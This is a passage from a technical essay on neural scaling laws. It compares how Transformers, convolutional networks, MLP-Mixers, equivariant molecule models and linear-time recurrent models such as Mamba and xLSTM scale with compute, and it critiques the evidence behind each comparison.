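| Evolved Transformer | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Universal Transformer | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.78 | – |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
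| LConv | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| DConv | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.11 | – |
| Performer | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.08 | – |
| ALBERT | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.07 | – |

The XL column is blank for the MoS-Transformer because its XL model reached a lower loss than any Transformer in the comparison. The other blanks are sizes that the researchers didn't train.

The evidence for a difference in scaling is strongest at the bottom of the table. The smallest LConv model almost matched the smallest Transformer, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.47 for the same compute, so tests of only the Tiny models would have made LConv look like a reasonable substitute. By the XL size, the Transformer needed about a seventh of the compute to match LConv's loss. The Performer and ALBERT started behind the Transformer and fell further back at every step. ALBERT's results are the easiest to explain, because scaling it up mostly means running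 the same weights more times. Its Large model uses 31.6 trillion FLOPs per pass, nearly as many as the Transformer's, but has only 34 million parameters to the Transformer's 738 million.

The GLU-Transformer's fitted slope is misleading in the opposite direction. Its lead over the Transformer shrinks from 0.12 nats at Tiny to 0.05 at Large, which lowers the slope. Measured in compute, however, the lead stays at a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 across those sizes, so the curves are close to parallel. The lead vanishes at XL, but that is only one model. If the model its own designers disowned is excluded, the Switch Transformer has a better claim to the best scaling than the ordinary Transformer, because its compute advantage grows from a factor of 1.2 at Tiny to 1.9 at Large.

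Some rankings reverse as models grow. LConv has a lower loss than the Mixer at the Small size (2.10 against 2.15) but a higher loss at XL (1.75 against 1.61), even though the XL Mixer uses less compute. Tay and colleagues' example is the Evolved Transformer, which does well on tasks at small sizes and then falls behind, but the evidence for this reversal is weaker. On SuperGLUE, the Evolved Transformer leads by 0.2 points at Tiny and 0.9 at Small and trails by 3.5 at Base. Ten repeated runs of the original T5 Base model had a standard deviation of 0.4 on SuperGLUE, so the early lead is hardly more than noise. On GLUE, it was already 2.4 points behind at the Small size.

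The Performer's result also needs a caveat, because its advantage is in long texts and this recipe used sequences of at most 512 tokens. The Base model used only 5% fewer FLOPs than the Transformer, so the comparison included the drawbacks of the Performer's cruder attention but almost none of the savings. Later evidence on how this kind of attention scales is mixed. *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025) found that it fell further behind gated linear-time designs as models grew, with the gap widening from about 14% at 140 million parameters to 20% at 1.7 billion. But *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that a modified version follows much the same power law as standard attention in models trained on images and text.

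### The fixed training set

All the models were trained on the same 34 billion tokens, so none of these curves is compute-optimal. The usual compute-optimal ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, but the smallest Transformer, with 16 million parameters, had about 2,100, and the XL version, with 2.9 billion, had about 12.

In the Chinchilla formula, fixing D turns the data penalty B/D^β into a constant, and the loss becomes

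L(N) = (E + B/D^β) + A/N^α

As the model grows, its loss approaches a floor that only more data could lower. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, the penalty for having only 34 billion training tokens is about 0.29 nats at every model size, while the penalty for limited model size falls from 1.50 nats at 16 million parameters to 0.25 at 2.9 billion. Those constants come from next-token prediction, so they are only a rough guide here, but they suggest that by the XL size the shortage of data mattered about as much as the limited model size.

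In the published version of the same study, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) defend training every model on the same amount of data. This kept a very large set of experiments manageable, and they expected the number of pretraining tokens to matter less because they fine-tuned every model until it stopped improving. That reasoning applies to the task scores but not to the perplexity slopes. A design whose gains flatten at large sizes may be unable to use more capacity, or it may just have needed more text. LConv's deficit is already large at the Base size, where the models had about 160 tokens per parameter, so a data shortage is unlikely to explain most of it. A shortage is a serious possibility for the XL models, especially the Switch model, which had about one token per stored parameter.

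Another limitation is that all the designs used the T5 recipe's optimizer and learning-rate schedule, which Google had developed for a Transformer. The published version acknowledges that some of the designs might work at larger scales with untried settings.

### Equal perplexity, unequal task scores

The study's most striking result concerns performance after pretraining. Three of the models below have a log-perplexity of 1.61, equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens, and two have 1.62.

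| Model | Parameters | Log-perplexity | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer Large | 1.0 billion | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Switch Transformer XL | 29.6 billion | 1.62 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 87.5 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer XL | 2.86 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

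On SuperGLUE, the Funnel model scores 10 points below the Transformer and the Mixer 19 points below, far more than run-to-run variation could explain. The Mixer's GLUE score is lower than the 66.2 that a Base-sized T5 reached without pretraining. Making the Mixer larger didn't reliably raise its GLUE score, which was 65.4, 64.4, 52.2 and 57.3 from Small to XL, although its perplexity improved at every step.

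The models that keep full attention in the encoder stay within about 3 points of one another here, but the gap is larger elsewhere. At a log-perplexity of 1.56, the MoS-Transformer Large scored 79.7 on SuperGLUE and the GLU-Transformer Large scored 74.3. Equal loss is a much better guide to task scores within a single architecture. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) summarises several studies in which models of different sizes, or with different amounts of training text, got similar task scores when their pretraining loss was the same.

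### Why the Mixer and the convolutions fail on tasks

Tay and colleagues' explanation is that many SuperGLUE tasks give the model two texts and ask how they relate. T5 joins the two into one input. In one test of inference, the model must decide whether "I hate pigeons" implies that the speaker's feelings towards pigeons are full of animosity. An encoder with self-attention can match "hate" with "animosity" directly, because it compares every token with every other token by content. A convolution combines only nearby tokens, and a Mixer combines positions with weights that don't depend on the words in them.

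The evidence comes from an earlier experiment, in which Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021, *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*) trained convolutional models and Transformers of about 230 million parameters. On seven datasets that involve classifying a single text, for example by sentiment or topic, the best of three convolutional designs beat the Transformer on six, mostly by a point or less. On MultiNLI, the inference test with paired sentences, the convolutions scored about 75% and the Transformer about 84%. On SQuAD, which pairs a question with a passage, the scores were about 70 and 90. When the researchers added a single layer of cross-attention to the convolutional encoder, its MultiNLI score rose to about 83%.

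This explanation fits the convolutional models well. It also suggests why perplexity didn't reveal the problem, since filling a short gap probably depends mostly on nearby words. It doesn't explain the Funnel Transformer's results, because that model's encoder has attention. Perhaps shortening the sequence discards details that the tasks need, but the study didn't test that.

*Pay Attention to MLPs* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) suggests that text models can scale without attention. It compares gMLP with Transformers of nearly equal size on a similar task of filling in masked words. Like the Mixer, gMLP combines positions with fixed weights, but it then multiplies the result into the token vectors, a step called gating. At about 60 million parameters, gMLP had a perplexity of 5.25 and the Transformer 4.91. At about 360 million, gMLP was slightly ahead, 3.43 against 3.47. In the same setup,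 a Mixer with 112 million parameters had a perplexity of 5.34, while a gMLP with 102 million had 4.35, so the Mixer's weakness on text seems to come largely from its lack of gating. gMLP compares a little less favourably on compute. In a longer training run, the large gMLP matched the Transformer's perplexity but used 26% more FLOPs.

The gMLP models show the same split between tasks, beating the Transformers at every size on a single-sentence sentiment test but losing at every size on MultiNLI, even where their perplexity was better. But the MultiNLI gap narrowed from 3.8 points in the smallest pair to 1.7 in the largest. Liu and colleagues closed the gap by adding one small attention head to each layer, 64 units wide where the Transformer had twelve heads totalling 768. In *Pretraining Without Attention* (2022), Wang, Yan and colleagues matched the GLUE accuracy of BERT, a widely used Transformer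 encoder, with a gated recurrent-style model that never compares pairs of words. An encoder therefore needs some way to relate distant pieces of text, but it doesn't have to be attention.

### Which conclusions hold

The broad claim that architectures scale differently still holds, because LConv, DConv and the Performer fall further behind in compute at every size, by factors much larger than any error in the fits. The claim about perplexity also holds, because two models with the same loss can score 19 points apart on the same benchmark, at least when their encoders relate distant words in different ways.

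The claim that the ordinary Transformer scales best is much weaker. It depends on fitted slopes that the published results don't reproduce, a Switch model that its builders advise readers to discount, and counting FLOPs instead of parameters. The data do support the claim that no alternative was clearly better than the Transformer at every size. The GLU-Transformer and MoS-Transformer were modestly ahead at most sizes, which is consistent with changes that shift the curve without altering its slope.

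The 2022 preprint advised caution before committing heavily to a design that drastically changes attention, and it named Mixers and Performers as generally high-risk. The 2023 version repeated the advice without naming them. Leaving out the names seems right, since the study tested only one version of each, under one training recipe. In a later blog post, *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias*, Tay points out the opposite risk, that researchers may discard an idea that does nothing for small models but would have helped large ones. Tay considers a tournament that scales up every idea in rounds and eliminates the losers, but thinks it could take far too much compute.

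Researchers now do something similar on a smaller budget. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a process that first compares designs by loss against compute, with shared baselines, and then trains 1-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion more for longer contexts. The first stage of pretraining uses about 150 tokens per parameter, so a shortage of data is much less likely to determine the ranking than it was for Google's largest models.

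## Built-in structure in image and molecule models

Convolutions did badly on text in Google's study, but researchers designed them for images. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and an object's position in the frame doesn't change what it is. Molecules have stricter regularities, since the laws of physics don't depend on a molecule's orientation. If built-in structure can change the slope of a scaling law, the effect should be easiest to see in image and molecule models.

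### Convolution and equivariance

The simplest neural network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), has no such built-in structure. It treats an image as one long list of pixels and connects every input to every unit of the next layer, with a separate weight for each connection. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way wouldn't affect how well it learns.

A convolution is an MLP layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, give the example of an image two pixels high and three wide, with a filter that covers two by two pixels. An MLP layer with two outputs would need 12 separate weights. The convolution has four, and its weight matrix is

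f₁ f₂ 0 f₃ f₄ 0
0 f₁ f₂ 0 f₃ f₄

The zeros in a convolutional layer's weight matrix build in the assumption that each output depends only on nearby pixels. The repeated weights build in the assumption that a pattern should be processed the same way wherever it appears, so shifting the image shifts the output by the same amount. This property is called equivariance. More generally, a network f is equivariant to a set of transformations if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the set and every input x. If a network that predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms is equivariant to rotations, rotating the molecule rotates the predicted forces. The molecule's energy is a single number and stays the same, which is called invariance.

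### Vision Transformers against convolutional networks

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which removes most image-specific structure. ViT cuts an image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. It has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers (ViTs) with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, by pretraining them on three datasets of labelled images and then fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard test of classification into 1,000 categories. When pretrained on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, a ViT with 307 million parameters reached 76.5% accuracy, while one with 86 million reached 77.9%. The larger model led by 85.2% to 84.0% with 14 million images, and by 87.1% to 84.2% with the 303 million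 images of Google's private JFT dataset. ResNets beat the ViTs on the smallest dataset and lost on the larger ones. On random subsets of JFT, a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute when both had 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

That crossover depends on the amount of training data, and it doesn't show how the two families scale with compute when data is plentiful. To compare them on compute, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained 18 models on all of JFT, including hybrids in which a small ResNet processes the image before a ViT does. They estimated that ViTs needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets. The table below gives compute multipliers over the ViT for ImageNet alone, calculated by interpolating between the published ViT results, with accuracy in place of loss.

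| Model | Training compute (10^18 FLOPs) | ImageNet accuracy | Multiplier over the ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers, double width | 199 | 82.1% | 0.45 |
| ResNet, 152 layers, double width | 563 | 85.0% | 0.54 |
| Same ResNet, trained twice as long | 1,126 | 85.6% | 0.41 |
| ResNet, 200 layers, triple width | 3,306 | 87.2% | 0.53 |
| Hybrid with ViT-B/32 | 106 | 84.9% | 2.7 |
| Hybrid with ViT-L/32 | 246 | 85.7% | 2.0 |
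| Hybrid with ViT-L/16 | 859 | 86.6% | 1.2 |
| Same hybrid, trained twice as long | 1,668 | 87.1% | 0.9 |

The ResNets stay about half as efficient as the ViT over a 17-fold range of compute, so their scaling curves appear to differ in coefficient but not in slope. The hybrids, which begin with a few convolutional layers, are the clearest case of an advantage that fades with scale. Those layers save more than half the compute for a small model but none for the largest.

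The ResNet may also have done worse because its design and training were outdated. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated a ResNet's design and training step by step to match those of newer Transformers, but kept the convolutions. It reports that the resulting network, ConvNeXt, competed with Transformers on accuracy and scalability.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this with far more compute. They pretrained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images, with 400 to 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips. As compute increased, the loss on held-out images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes. After fine-tuning, the largest network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Published ViTs had reached 90.2% and 90.3% with an estimated 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours respectively.

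Smith and colleagues didn't train the ViTs, and they measured compute in chip time, on chips that suit NFNets particularly well. They also gave no exponent for either family. Still, a family with a clearly flatter slope would probably have fallen behind at 110,000 core-hours, and the NFNets hadn't.

More recent comparisons confirm that convolution helps most when data is scarce. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trained a ResNet and a ViT from scratch on 100 to 40,000 animal photographs and measured epistemic error, the part of the error due to incomplete learning. Over that range, the ResNet's epistemic error fell from 0.160 to 0.026 nats, while the ViT's fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves for Small and Limited Data* (2026) describes a way to add information about image layout to ViTs. The method gave only marginal gains for base-size models trained on all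 of ImageNet, but substantial gains for models with hundreds of millions of parameters fine-tuned on little data. The value of the added structure therefore seems to depend more on the amount of data than on the size of the model.

### An MLP with no image structure

A ViT still has some built-in structure, since it works on patches and applies the same weights to each one. Bachmann and colleagues tested whether scale could make up for a lack of built-in structure by training MLPs of up to 124 million parameters on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

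Without pretraining, the best MLP reached only 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 31.7% on ImageNet. A small ResNet reached 93.2% and 69.7%, although it was given the images at their original resolution. After pretraining on 12 million images, the best MLP reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10 but only 43.3% on ImageNet. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised the ImageNet score to 51.5%, which suggests that the network had trouble with off-centre objects.

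Much of the improvement depended on data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images, here flipped, cropped or blended. An MLP got 69.9% on CIFAR-10 when pretrained without it and 91.5% when pretrained with it. Bachmann and colleagues also found that augmentation led the network to learn more localised features, so it learned from the altered copies part of the structure that a convolution builds in.

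The MLPs' test error fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.12 to 0.35 depending on the dataset. These exponents are for classification error, so they aren't comparable with exponents for loss. As compute C increased, the optimal number of parameters grew as C^0.35 and the optimal number of images as C^0.65, whereas under the Chinchilla rule for language models, parameters and training tokens both grow as C^0.5. An MLP has to use more of its compute on examples because it has more to learn from them.

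Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias, and their results support this for small photographs. On ImageNet, however, their best MLP did much worse than a small ResNet that had no pretraining, and they expected that MLPs would need billions of images to overtake convolutional networks.

### Models compared with the primate visual system

The pattern is similar when image models are judged by how closely they resemble primate vision. Primates recognise objects using a series of brain areas called the ventral stream. Neuroscientists score artificial networks by how well a linear formula can predict recorded brain activity from the network's internal activity. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 image classifiers on datasets ranging from one image per category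 to the full set, then scored them against neural recordings and primates' recognition behaviour.

ResNets and other fully convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well before any training. ViTs and ConvNeXt started much lower and needed far more images to catch up. When data was limited, CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections modelled on the brain, matched the recordings better than all of them. With more data, the families converged.

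Part of this convergence comes from a ceiling on the neural score, which can make parallel curves look convergent, as a loss floor does. Across all the models, the score followed S = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16), with C in units of 10^13 FLOPs, so it would stay below 0.48 at any amount of compute. But the ceiling can't explain a change in the ranking. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the comparison to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and humans and found that ViTs could overtake CORnet-S at larger scales.

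The benefit of built-in structure also depended on the training objective. Gokce and Schrimpf found that a small ViT reached a given level of alignment in far fewer steps with self-supervised methods, which train a network to treat altered copies of an image alike, than with ordinary labels. A ResNet progressed at about the same rate either way.

### Rigid bodies: the same slope and a lasting lead

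The assumptions behind convolution are only roughly true of photographs. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) studied a symmetry that holds exactly. Their models predicted how colliding three-dimensional objects move. In this problem, rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene changes the answer in the same way. They compared an ordinary Transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, using training budgets of 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs.

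The fitted compute exponents were 0.268 for the ordinary Transformer (95% confidence interval 0.213–0.284) and 0.236 for the equivariant one (0.212–0.267). The intervals overlap, so there is no evidence of a difference in slope. At equal compute, the equivariant model's loss was about half the ordinary Transformer's. By the fitted curves, an ordinary Transformer trained with 3 × 10^17 FLOPs uses about 20 times as much compute as an equivariant one needs to reach the same loss, and about 13 times as much at 10^19 FLOPs. If the central estimates held, the ordinary Transformer would catch up at around 10^27 FLOPs, but the intervals are wide enough that it might never do so.

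Data augmentation closed the ordinary Transformer's gap with the equivariant one in data efficiency, but not in compute efficiency. When the models trained on a small dataset for thousands of passes, the ordinary Transformer matched the equivariant one if it saw randomly rotated copies of the examples. When every example was new, rotating the examples made no difference, and the equivariant model still performed better.

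These multipliers are based on nominal FLOPs, an idealised count of operations. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, and Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same nominal FLOPs could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. A gap that large could cancel most of a 13-fold advantage, though faster software could narrow the gap.

### Molecules: a slope that changes with the design

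*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found a large difference in slope between four network designs. The networks predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms, which chemists would otherwise calculate with slow quantum-mechanical methods. Each model trained for one pass over 34 million molecules. All four designs pass messages between neighbouring atoms, but they represent geometry differently. The last column below follows from the exponents because the researchers set the loss floor to zero.

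| Design | Geometric information | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | Relative positions, with no rotation rule | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

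Each tenfold increase in the unconstrained network's compute multiplies its disadvantage against eSEN by about 4.4. The corresponding factor for LSTMs against Transformers was 1.9. The slopes ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured GPU-hours instead of FLOPs.

They then tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry. In one test, they added a training penalty for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule, which took six times the compute and left the exponent unchanged. In another, they trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. Rotated copies prevented overfitting and brought the exponent back to about 0.14, but the gap to eSEN kept growing.

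The richness of a network's geometric information seems to matter more than the symmetry itself. EGNN obeys the rotation rule exactly, yet its exponent is much closer to the unconstrained network's than to eSEN's, and most of the spread is among networks that all respect the symmetry. This would also explain why Brehmer and colleagues, who compared two similar Transformers, found no difference in slope. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than Ngo and Ravanbakhsh draw when they say that designers shouldn't leave models to discover symmetry for themselves.

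The unconstrained baseline may also have been weak. It got worse as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added layers, while the other designs improved, and they left out ordinary Transformers because training them was unstable. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, successfully trained an ordinary Transformer on molecules from the same collection. Its loss fell predictably with size, and a version with 1 billion parameters was competitive on some measures with a physics-based network trained with the same compute. On the curves that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted, the unconstrained network's loss at 10^17 FLOPs is more than four times eSEN's, and the gap widens with more compute. The Transformer's results are hard to reconcile with those curves unless it scales much better than their baseline.

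Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* with a network that has no built-in rotation rule. On large datasets it could be more accurate and faster than constrained models, although unconstrained networks often needed more passes through the data. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes the question as still under debate.

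### Why a bias fades or lasts

How the advantage of built-in structure changes with scale depends partly on whether a flexible network has to learn the missing structure once or repeatedly. If learning it takes a fixed amount of compute, K, the structured design's compute multiplier is 1 + K/C, where C is its own compute, and the multiplier shrinks towards 1 as C grows. The hybrids in the ViT study roughly fit this pattern. For the three smaller hybrids in the table, the plain ViT needed between 150 and 260 × 10^18 more FLOPs to reach the same accuracy, even though the hybrids' own compute rose eightfold. At larger scales, the saving disappeared.

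A network without built-in rotational symmetry may need to see more rotated copies of a molecule as it becomes more precise. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many it needs by dividing the surface of a sphere around an atom, 4 Å in radius, into squares 0.1 Å wide, the distance over which the energy changes noticeably. This gives about 20,000 orientations, or 80,000 at twice the precision. Because the answers in these physics problems are almost free of noise, bigger models keep gaining precision, and a network without the symmetry would have to keep refining its approximation of it. That could explain a lasting or even growing gap between networks with and without the symmetry, though no one has tested this directly.

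Whether a structured design keeps its lead also depends on whether its built-in assumption is exactly true. Suppose that at compute C a structured design has the loss E + δ + A_s·C^(−γ) and a flexible one has E + A_f·C^(−γ), where A_s is smaller than A_f and δ is the error from a slightly wrong assumption. The flexible design overtakes when (A_f − A_s)·C^(−γ) falls below δ. With γ = 0.10, halving δ multiplies the compute needed to reach this crossover by 1,024, so a small error in the assumption could go unnoticed in any feasible experiment. If the assumption is exact, δ is zero and the structured design keeps its lead, unless the flexible one has a steeper slope.

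Rotation symmetry is exact in this sense, but locality in images is not, because distant parts of a picture can be related. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in a ViT draw on most of the image even in the lowest layers. But a deep convolutional network can also combine distant pixels after enough layers, which would keep δ small and may explain why NFNets could still match ViTs.

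Finally, networks learn some kinds of structure from examples much more easily than others. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that larger datasets, larger models and better training did more to make image networks equivariant than an architectural change designed for that purpose. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found that Transformers learn invariance efficiently for angle-preserving symmetries of three-dimensional space. It cites AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, as the best-known system to replace its predecessor's equivariant design with data augmentation.

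Nearly all molecule models are designed to ignore the order in which a molecule's atoms are listed, including those that Bigi and colleagues call unconstrained. If an atom has 30 neighbours, they can be listed in 30! orders, about 10^32, which is far too many for a model to learn from reordered copies of the training data. The ordinary Transformer in the rigid-body study also ignores order, since it receives its inputs as an unordered set. The debate over built-in symmetry in molecule models is therefore about rotations, which are among the easier symmetries to learn.

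## Linear-time recurrent models against Transformers

An LSTM summarizes all the text it has processed in a memory of fixed size. On text, LSTMs did much worse than attention-based models, but their work per token stays the same however long the text gets. Newer recurrent language models keep this property, train well on parallel hardware and reach billions of parameters. They are therefore a better test than the one-layer LSTM of 2017 of whether a fixed-size memory is enough.

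### Why attention gets more expensive with length

In a text of T tokens, each attention head compares every token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. This takes about T²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples them. In a layer of width d, matching keys and averaging values takes about 2Td operations per token. The rest of the layer processes each token separately and takes about 24d² operations per token, regardless of T. Matching and averaging therefore add a fraction T/(12d) to the rest of the layer's computation, which is the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. With 8,192 tokens, that fraction is 133% for a layer of width 512 and 17% for one of width 4,096.

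### A recurrent state that hardware can compute in parallel

A state-space model replaces the comparisons with a running state h. At each token x_t it computes

h_t = A_t·h_(t−1) + B_t·x_t

and reads its output from h_t. Since h never gets larger, total cost grows only in proportion to T. Early state-space models used the same A and B at every position and so couldn't keep one token and ignore the next. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the update depend on the current token. In the simplest case it becomes

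h_t = (1 − g_t)·h_(t−1) + g_t·x_t

where the gate g_t lies between 0 and 1. In a test that required copying a few tokens scattered among filler, this change raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%.

Mamba's gate resembles an LSTM's, but it depends only on the current token. An LSTM calculates its gates partly from the previous hidden state, so it can't begin a step before finishing the last one. In Mamba, two successive updates, h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁ and h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂, combine into h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form. Hardware can therefore save time by merging neighbouring steps in pairs, then merging the pairs, instead of computing the hidden states one by one.

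The xLSTM (extended LSTM) comes from a group in Linz that includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM. The version in the scaling study of Beck and colleagues has a matrix C as its memory:

C_t = f_t·C_(t−1) + i_t·v_t k_tᵀ

The gates f and i work as in an LSTM, and k and v are a key and a value, as in attention. Multiplying C by a query retrieves the stored values much as the Performer does, except that the Performer has no forget gate.

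Beck and colleagues give operation counts that show how much the xLSTM saves by replacing attention with a memory step. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the memory step takes under 5 million operations per token in each layer, while attention over 8,192 tokens takes 68 million. The rest of the layer takes about 400 million in either design.

### Early scaling comparisons

Gu and Dao trained models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a large, mixed text dataset, using the Chinchilla split between model size and training data. Mamba was the first attention-free model to match a Transformer with an up-to-date recipe. They published this comparison as a plot, without scaling exponents.

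The better-known claim, that Mamba matches Transformers twice its size, comes from a comparison with Pythia, an older family of Transformers trained on the same text. At 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba's perplexity was 6.22 and Pythia's was 6.73, and even a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia reached only 6.51. But Mamba only matched the stronger Transformer recipe, so part of its lead over Pythia probably comes from Pythia's older recipe.

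Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, fitted scaling exponents for three linear-time designs and for LLaMA, Meta's Transformer, using six sizes of each from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Without subtracting an irreducible loss, they found that loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.080 for LLaMA and −0.075 to −0.077 for the others. They describe the scaling as similar, which is fair, though loss fell slightly faster with compute for LLaMA than for any of the others.

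However, the fits are loose. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times tokens, so the exponents for the best size and the best amount of data should add up to about 1, but they add up to 1.22 for LLaMA and about 1.1 for the other three. The researchers also used one learning rate for every size.

### The xLSTM scaling study

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTMs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with compute budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. Together they used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, about half as much as Chinchilla. Most runs used sequences of 8,192 tokens. One group of runs varied model size at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and another varied it at a fixed compute budget.

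The xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget. For the first group of runs, the researchers fitted loss as a power of compute, again without a loss floor, so the exponents below aren't values of γ.

| Tokens per parameter | xLSTM exponent | Transformer exponent | Fall in the xLSTM's multiplier per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 14% |
| 44 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 10% |
| 110 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 5% |
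| 220 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 550 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 9% |
| 1,100 | 0.047 | – | – |

The two families have nearly equal slopes, but the Transformer's is steeper in every row where both have a value. The last column, calculated with the same formula as for LSTMs and Transformers, gives the percentage by which the xLSTM's compute multiplier shrinks with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The table has no error bars, and rounding could account for much of a difference of 0.001, so the difference in slopes alone would be weak evidence of convergence.

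### One line of loss against parameters

For each fixed compute budget, Beck and colleagues found the model size with the lowest loss. When they plotted the loss of these compute-optimal models against parameter count, the Transformers and the xLSTMs fell close to a single line. At equal size, then, replacing attention with a fixed-size memory barely raised average loss, which is very different from the result for classic LSTMs.

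The xLSTM outperforms the Transformer because the same amount of compute can train a larger model. At 10^20 FLOPs, the fitted curves give an optimal training set of about 17 to 18 billion tokens for both architectures, but the optimal Transformer has about 720 million parameters and the optimal xLSTM about 1.05 billion. The xLSTM uses less compute to mix tokens, which leaves more for additional layers and greater width.

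If the two families share exactly the same line, the compute multiplier is the ratio of the budgets at which they reach the same size. It is 2.4 at 100 million parameters, 1.9 at 2 billion and 1.65 at 8 billion. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the largest of these budgets, 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, corresponds to a Transformer of only about 2 billion parameters. The multiplier falls by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, which is within the range that the exponents imply.

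Much of this decline is explained by attention's share of the computation, T/(12d), which shrinks as models get wider at a fixed context length. The Transformer's slightly steeper curve may therefore reflect only this shrinking overhead, rather than a difference in how well the two designs use additional parameters.

*On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* gives some outside support for the shared line. It finds similar power laws for standard and linear attention, also relating loss to parameter count, but fits them to only three sizes of vision model.

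### Context length and the counting of operations

Beck and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget runs with sequences of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. The table below is derived from their fitted curves. The fourth column divides the compute of the best-trained Transformer with 1 billion parameters by that of the equivalent xLSTM. The fifth shows the part of that ratio due to lower compute per token.

| Context length | Best Transformer at 10^20 FLOPs | Best xLSTM at 10^20 FLOPs | Compute ratio at 1 billion parameters | Part due to cheaper tokens |
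|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 810 million | 1.11 billion | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| 8,192 | 720 million | 1.05 billion | 1.91 | 1.44 |
| 16,384 | 610 million | 1.05 billion | 2.59 | 1.90 |

As the context grows, the best Transformer shrinks by a quarter while the best xLSTM barely changes. The xLSTM's advantage therefore depends on how both are used, and it could grow with scale if developers lengthen the context faster than they widen the model. Counting compute as 6ND would hide this by lowering the ratio at 16,384 tokens from 2.59 to 1.36, making the advantage seem smaller at long contexts than at short ones.

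The first row is harder to explain. At 2,048 tokens, attention adds only about 7% to the compute per token, yet the Transformer needs 75% more compute in total. Nearly all of the difference arises because the best 1-billion-parameter Transformer trains on 24.6 billion tokens and the best xLSTM on 15 billion. Lower compute per token can't account for that gap. The recurrent layers may learn more from each token, or the training recipe may suit them better. The estimates of the best size are also imprecise, because loss changes little near the minimum of each curve.

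### Whether the baseline was strong enough

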